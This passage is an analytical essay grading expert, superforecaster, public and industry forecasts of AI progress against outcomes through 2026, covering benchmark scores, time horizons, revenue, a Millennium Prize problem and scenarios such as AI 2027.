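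The median forecast dates for 28 milestones have now passed. If the forecasts were not biased toward early or late dates, about 14 of those milestones should have arrived on time. Six had done so by 2023, or eight if speech transcription and 3D models count. Eight others had already missed their dates, one by only half a year. The remaining twelve or so, which include a song good enough for the US Top 40 and working out the laws of physics in a virtual world, could still put the total above or below 14.

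The sizes of the errors are much less balanced. Where the 2016 researchers are known to have been too optimistic, the gap established so far is a few years. They were too pessimistic by decades on the two mathematical milestones, Putnam problems and theorems. Those two would account for almost all of an average of the signed errors in this table, but only two of the twelve milestones in a count.

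By 2022 researchers had corrected much of this. They moved their forecast dates 29 years earlier for theorems and 24 years earlier for the Putnam, the two largest changes on the list. Their Putnam forecast, with a five-year lead time, was off by only about two years, much better than their forecasts of what ChatGPT would do a few months later.

### Problems of Millennium Prize rank

In 2023 Grace added a harder mathematical task, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The combined forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. The next survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026. Its median forecast for this task was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost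 everyone underestimated it*.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether the standard equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The wait was 21 months, or 6% of the roughly thirty years the researchers had expected.

The breadth of AI's results makes it hard to attribute the early arrival to a lucky choice of problem. By October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. One early result alone would normally be weak evidence against a median of 2054, because someone who gives a 50% chance by then will usually leave at least a small chance for 2026, and a single problem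 might happen to suit the methods of the day.

Todd, who also expected slower progress, had thought the gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights might be wider. Many others may have assumed the same, since AI had for years visibly succeeded on exam questions but almost never on open problems. Experts still disagreed in 2025, when a quarter of one panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

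### Every task, or every occupation

Grace asks the survey's best-known question, about human-level AI, in two ways. Some respondents predict when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others predict the same for every *occupation*. In 2016 the combined forecast was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 77 years later. The gap has appeared each time:

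| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and try to think of a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to give later dates. They may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or imagine employers replacing people, although the question is only about feasibility. Also, only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that no major disruption will hold science back.

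Adamczewski found that individual answers about tasks varied widely but without a sharp divide. For occupations, when he read off respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100, one large group was near zero and another was near certainty. The combined forecast falls between the two groups, at a date that represents few people's views. When he merged the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations, he got a median of 2073, 26 years later than the 2047 that most reports of the survey quoted.

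Whether a forecast overestimated or underestimated progress can depend on which wording of the question is used to grade it. If machines become able to do all human work in 2050, the researchers surveyed in 2016 will have underestimated progress by 11 years on the wording about tasks and by 88 on the other. If it happens in 2090, they will have overestimated progress by 29 years on the tasks wording and underestimated it by 48 on the other. Reporting only the tasks date makes the researchers' forecasts look bolder than they were.

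### A fixed distance from today

Respondents with no worked-out view still have to give a number. They can choose it by how far away the milestone feels, which may change little from year to year. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years in the future. As Alexander explains, thirty years is close enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to ask which current research will lead to it.

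The 2016 and 2022 surveys allow a test, because they asked the same questions six years apart. If researchers had kept to their dates, the medians would not have moved. If they had kept to a fixed distance, the medians would have moved six years later. Alexander found that the median movement was three years, about halfway between. (The mean was only about one year, because the forecasts for theorems, the Putnam and a bestselling novel moved so far in the other direction.)

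The three-year figure probably overstates how much researchers tend to push their forecasts back. For eight of the 32 milestones, the median date from the 2016 survey had already passed by 2022, so anyone who believed that AI had not reached them had to name a later date. Among the other 24, the median shift was one year, and even that is partly an effect of round numbers. Eight of those 24 moved from 2026 to 2027, or from exactly ten years away to exactly five. Three others, including the 5K race, were ten years away in both surveys. In the 2022 survey, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly five or ten years off. Researchers seem to have sorted the milestones into a few rough distances, so how far a milestone's date moved depended on whether they had put it in a different group.

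AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the forecast for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every task, went from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 years away in 2022. The date barely moved, as it should when nothing surprising has happened. After ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier in a single year, while the dates for the 32 individual milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

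Where researchers do have this habit, their forecasts can err in either direction, depending on when they are asked. Suppose they always say a milestone is six years away, and it arrives in 2023. Those asked in 2012 will have predicted a date five years too early, those asked in 2017 will have been right, and those asked in 2022 will have predicted a date five years too late. This would explain how one survey could look so good and the next so bad without researchers having become worse at forecasting. Alexander points out that in both surveys they put easy-sounding milestones about three years away, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. By 2022, many of the middling ones were only months away.

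The forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem fit the same pattern. In 2023, researchers expected a solution to take 27 years, and in December 2024 they expected it to take about 30. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the expected wait had not shortened, and the solution came less than two years after the second forecast.

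## How are the forecasts of the 2025 expert panel turning out?

The researchers who answered Grace's surveys were not paid extra for accurate forecasts, and people could dispute whether AI had reached many of the milestones. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel to deal with both problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

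The organisers send out five or six questions about once a month, with written rules for settling each one and recent data for comparison. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, participants usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the range between those percentiles should contain the outcome half the time. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and participants can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Low effort is therefore a less plausible explanation for any errors here than it was for the Hypermind crowd.

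The experts who took part differed somewhat from those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about advanced AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. They also found few differences between the four kinds of expert, so people in the AI industry did not expect noticeably faster progress than economists did.

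### FrontierMath

In the first survey, in summer 2025, participants forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes 300 questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to ones that even Fields Medal winners find challenging. Epoch AI gave eight teams of outstanding undergraduates and specialists four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than the average team but lower than the teams' combined answers.

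That model held the record, 19%, when the panel made its forecasts. The median expert expected the record to reach 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public expected 27%, 38% and 50% for the same dates, and the superforecasters' forecasts were close to the experts'. According to Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts with actual results, the record reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

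The panel's forecast for 2025 was mildly off. The typical expert's 75th percentile for that date was 41%, so the result fell within that expert's range, though near the top. The median forecast in a separate AI Digest survey was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls those forecasters "basically right".

The longer forecasts did much worse. The typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030 was a score of 93%, which left a one-in-four chance of a higher score, and AI passed 93% more than four years before that date. The experts had expected AI to take about five and a half years to reach 75%, but it took at most fourteen months. The error was more than three quarters of the expected time, about the same proportion as the Hypermind crowd's error on MATH.

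In their written explanations, some participants with low forecasts said the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat part of an S-shaped curve. Others pointed to a shortage of good mathematical training data, or doubted that AI companies cared about mathematics. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

Participants with high forecasts often cited progress on older benchmarks, such as the rise in MATH scores from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. One of them concluded that a FrontierMath score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028. This forecaster had taken the surprising progress on MATH into account when forecasting FrontierMath, but still expected slower progress than what followed.

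### Fifteen programming problems

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

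These percentages come from very few problems. A reader of the institute's results pointed out that the hard section had only 15 at the time. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems. The four leading models had each solved one, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 refuted the forecast by solving five.

The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the panel's question counts the best score on any set, so one easy set could permanently raise the record. Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. Luck on a problem or two cannot explain the forecast's error, but 15 problems are too few to measure that error exactly.

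Shortly before the panel began, the Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar error among biosecurity experts. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published in July 2025, reports that most of the experts expected AI to match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work only after 2030. AI did so in early 2025. As with the milestones that ChatGPT reached in 2022, the experts thought a capability was years away when AI companies already had it or would soon have it. This is only one capability, so it cannot show how often such experts are wrong.

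### Time horizons, revenue and work hours

In the panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

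A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December amounts to slightly more than tripling each year. One participant in the panel's first survey had read METR's results as implying a four- to tenfold rise each year, and the organisers, Murphy and colleagues, thought the actual rate was probably in that range. The experts' median in 2026 therefore implied slower growth than the organisers had thought likely in November 2025.

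| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Close to experts | 27% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Close to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | Below 23% | Below 23% | At least 33% |
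| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

Forecasts of company revenue were also too low. Todd reports that the superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.

The forecast for the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI is hard to classify as too low or too high. The median expert expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, and the 2025 figure was 5.7%. But the organisers had shown participants a 2024 estimate of 2%, which the economists behind it later revised to about 4.1%. The experts had expected the share to double in about a year, and by the revised figures it grew by only about 40%. They therefore underestimated the level but overestimated the growth, though they might have forecast slower growth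 if they had seen the higher starting figure.

Only the forecasts of FrontierMath scores and work hours for 2025 have reached their dates. Both outcomes were above the experts' median but within the typical expert's middle range. The larger misses are in forecasts for later dates, where early-grading bias applies. Those forecasts were too low, but any forecasts for the same dates that are too high can't be shown wrong yet.

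### Todd's own forecasts

Todd also graded his own predictions. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He counts about three of the article's informal predictions for the end of 2026 as on track and three or four as too slow.

He made five formal forecasts on the panel's subjects. Three outcomes are within his intervals so far. Progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, has been much faster than he forecast, even though his forecasts were higher than most. He had expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. His median for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was six hours, about twice the panel's, and he thinks it is on track. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be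 too high.

Todd blames two mistakes for his early misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he was unsure the faster pace would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when growth that doubles a score of 2% would also take 10% to 20%. This rule works only at low scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate afterwards, but those later forecasts also had less time to go wrong.

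He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The panel's figures clearly support this for the public. They are weaker evidence of a gap between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups' medians were close on FrontierMath and the superforecasters' median was slightly higher on the time horizon.

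### A Millennium Prize problem under the two-year rule

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups' answers were similar. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after these forecasts.

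The forecasts for 2027 will nevertheless score very well. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes solution cannot meet them before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no.

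A 10% forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.1² = 0.01, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). If the organisers went by the date of the solution instead, it would score 0.9² = 0.81. Todd calls his own 7% forecast for December 2027 "woefully off", but it will probably count as a good forecast under the panel's rules.

Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the other participants. He suspected that the rule might explain some of their low forecasts for 2030. If so, those forecasts were weak evidence of what AI could do. But some participants doubted the technology itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) quotes one specialist who thought current AI could not do this sort of creative mathematical work "at all".

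A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had the largest influence on Mayland's forecast. In January 2025 he said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Participants with high forecasts often cited the remark as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The solution came from a different company, about twenty months after the remark.

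### How the panel has changed its mind

The organisers have repeated one of their first questions, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

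Over nine months, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. But among participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, despite news of rapid progress.

The superforecasters have moved more than the experts, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. In spring 2026, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group. The institute reports that they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, while domain experts gave 9%. The order of the groups has changed, but the two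 questions are too different to measure the size of the shift.

The panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with ones that superforecasters made in 2024. The panel's superforecasters again gave the earliest median date, 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling them optimists on this evidence. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from quick access to data. The organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually pass the human score by chance. Superforecasters who named an early date often added that the achievement would mean little. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason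 to stress this.)

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). This makes 2028 look more realistic than 2030 or 2033 as the year AI outperforms them, although parity falls short of that milestone.

Superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts mainly on questions about how well AI will do on a test. They gave lower forecasts than the experts for driverless taxis and AI's electricity use, and they still expect AI to have slightly less effect on society by 2040.

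### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's most quoted early result was a misreading. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a Pulitzer-level novel and finish years of research in weeks or months. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, and contrasted the 23% with company leaders' much bolder predictions.

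The organisers asked participants what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would therefore answer 20% for rapid progress. Readers cannot infer a scenario's probability from its predicted share of votes, just as they cannot infer a candidate's chance of winning from a forecast that she will get 55% of the vote.

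Readers pointed this out soon after publication, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The error does not affect forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons or work hours.

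Another reader objected to the slow scenario, which includes robots that can load a dishwasher at home. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a capable household robot until mid-2032. A participant who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could only classify that outcome as slow, so the 28% may include people who expected very little to change.

### What could still turn out slower than forecast

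Several of the panel's end-of-2026 questions close within weeks, but its forecasts of how widely people will use AI are the most likely to prove too high. Experts expected AI to account for 7% of American electricity use by 2030, up from about 1%, and drugs discovered with AI to bring in 25% of the sales of newly approved drugs by 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% for the drug sales. These outcomes depend on power stations and clinical trials as well as on how capable AI becomes, and a trial can take years however good the AI is.

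Driverless taxis are the clearest candidate for an overestimate. They provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, the public 5% and 12%, and the superforecasters 2% and 8%. The share would have to roughly triple every year to reach 7% by the end of 2027. Mayland assumed it would double each year, which gives 2.2%. Another participant extrapolated from the planned fleet growth of Waymo, the largest operator, and got 1.4% by January 2028. If either is right, the experts' 2027 forecast will be at least three times too high.

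## Did people who expected fast progress come closer?

Most of the experts and superforecasters on the 2025 panel expected slower progress than AI has made. Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, expected much faster progress, and all of their forecasts for 2025 have come due. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, mostly followers of AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that its effects would be as bad as human extinction.

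Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that the panel also forecast later.

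| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

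These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the Hypermind crowd of 2021. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Between 110 and 150 people per question also gave 80% credible intervals. An average of 81% of those intervals contained the result on the five benchmarks, compared with only 58% on revenue.

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because it combined a group that guessed too low with one that guessed too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the respondents on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after. The early group's median was about 30 points too low, and the late group's was about 10 points too high. The 2025 panel's experts, who made their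 forecasts for the same date about half a year later, were nine points too low. On this question, people who expected fast progress and had seen o3 missed by about as much as the experts did, but in the opposite direction.

### What respondents wrote

A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, the largest miss among the benchmarks, many said the tasks were hard without working out what the recent trend implied. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies train specifically for the benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Many therefore forecast a score near the ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 81%,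 since 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in its own tests.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. It listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, with an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the figure they saw by two or three. Tripling the corrected figure would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

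They also underestimated dangerous capabilities. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. Those figures imply one or two increases, but all three happened. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to an untrained person.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Two equally accurate groups would show a gap this large by chance about 39% of the time. Higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, so neither forecasting high nor forecasting low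 gave an advantage across all the benchmarks.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, meaning far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The scenario includes enough figures to check against events. In February 2026, two of its authors did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

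They measure progress with a pace multiplier, where 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and companies in the scenario reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain also gives a multiplier. The scenario had the SWE-bench Verified record rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, a gain of 13 points. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the pace was about a fifth.

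Averaged over categories, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the 65% figure because they see computing power as less central to the pace of AI than what the systems can do.

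Some of the individual grades are hard to interpret. The lowest, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, rather than because the speed-up had grown slowly since then. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the curve the authors had meant to publish predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the one they did publish, which contained an error.

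By July 2026 a preliminary update had raised the overall pace to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. The authors dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, before calculating that range, so the change in the list may account for part of the rise. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's predictions throughout. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

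AI 2027 is a scenario rather than a median forecast, so a pace of 75% does not mean that its authors' own forecasts were too fast by a quarter. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all coming true. The likeliest date for a milestone can also be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years, the likeliest single year is 2027 but the median is 2030. A scenario writer might well choose 2027. Todd classifies AI 2027 as a forecast of this likeliest course, with dates earlier than its authors' medians.

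The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. He and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025, and by February 2026 his median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. That spring, the AI Futures Project reported that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Evidently, people who expect fast progress can also underestimate it, especially after a slow year has made them more cautious.

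Naam (2026) judges the AI 2027 scenario much more harshly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use by their own staff, he estimates that the scenario's 80% time horizons were more than 110 times longer than those the companies see in daily work. But the scenario's curve was a forecast of METR's measurements, which have roughly kept up with the intended version of the curve. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that METR's tidy tasks are a poor guide to messy work than that the authors misjudged the pace on those tasks. It does count against reading the scenario as a forecast of what AI would do in an office.

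### Company leaders

Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expect in six months will take six to 18. The best-known test is a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. At a March 2025 event, transcribed in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) gave the twelve-month prediction without the "may".

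Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. His forecast was too early even if he meant Anthropic's own, which is the reading most favorable to him. The six months ended in September 2025, and in October AI was probably writing closer to half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. The share rose from low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world*. If it reached 90% soon afterwards, the wait was between 14 and 18 months. That is just within Todd's range for a forecast of six months, but too long for a forecast of three months, for which the range ends at nine.

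The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If AI wrote exactly 80% of it, people would still have written 1.6 times as much as the engineers used to produce in total. AI could therefore have written most of the code without people writing any less.

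Amodei made a safer prediction at the same event, that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. A model at that level could help an untrained person make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic moved to that level in 2025, but it sets and applies the standard itself, so Amodei was partly predicting his own company's decision.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he suggested that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering end to end (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*). The twelve months end next month. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure isn't a direct measure of software engineering, since research includes much besides programming,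 but it makes it look unlikely that AI will do all of software engineering by January.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called 2025 "the year of AI agents", meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. That October, Fortune (2025) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "still need a lot of work". By the end of the year, Huang was half right. Programmers had taken up coding agents quickly, and by September Anthropic's was earning over $500 million a year at its current rate. But agents for errands such as booking travel had struggled to find users. The larger jump in the use of coding agents came in early 2026, a few months later than Huang had forecast.

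Todd's rule holds in most of these cases. It also fits Hassabis's remark about a Millennium Prize problem, if a solution by another company counts, since that solution took twenty months instead of eighteen. But Todd drew the rule from the same eighteen months of events, and an outcome is unlikely to fall outside a range that runs from the stated date to three times the wait. The range is even wider for distant dates. In March 2025 Amodei was 70% to 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or perhaps four years. If the range grows in proportion to the wait, the rule would allow any date from 2027 to 2037.

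Anthropic has also given a firmer date for such systems, early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%, under a strict definition. If that estimate is right, this prediction will probably turn out to be the leaders' largest overestimate. Their record so far consists mostly of claims about software, which were far more accurate than their older promises about driverless cars.

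### Cotra's grades for herself

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey. She had answered a week before OpenAI announced o3, and when she graded herself, she found she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She pointed out that people usually accuse forecasters of underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

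Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was slightly above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. In March she replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours. She based the change partly on the new 12-hour estimate, though she did not take that figure literally. She also cited the new model's success, at least once each, on 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

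In January, Cotra listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four of them. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. That forecast failed eight months later with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Cotra was among the most accurate forecasters for 2025 and expected faster progress than most people, but she too underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

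### The scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's development that he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares its claims with what happened. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and later expected agents to work in teams. He expected AI revenue by 2023 to cover training runs costing over $100 million. He was about right on the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024.

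His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. He had expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, such as one for a Christian coalition. Reviewing the essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he basically missed on propaganda, which grew less than he feared, and was probably just wrong about persuasion.

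The essay also predicted some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write that scenario, notes that AI first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, whereas the essay predicted 2025. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas the essay predicted mid-2024.

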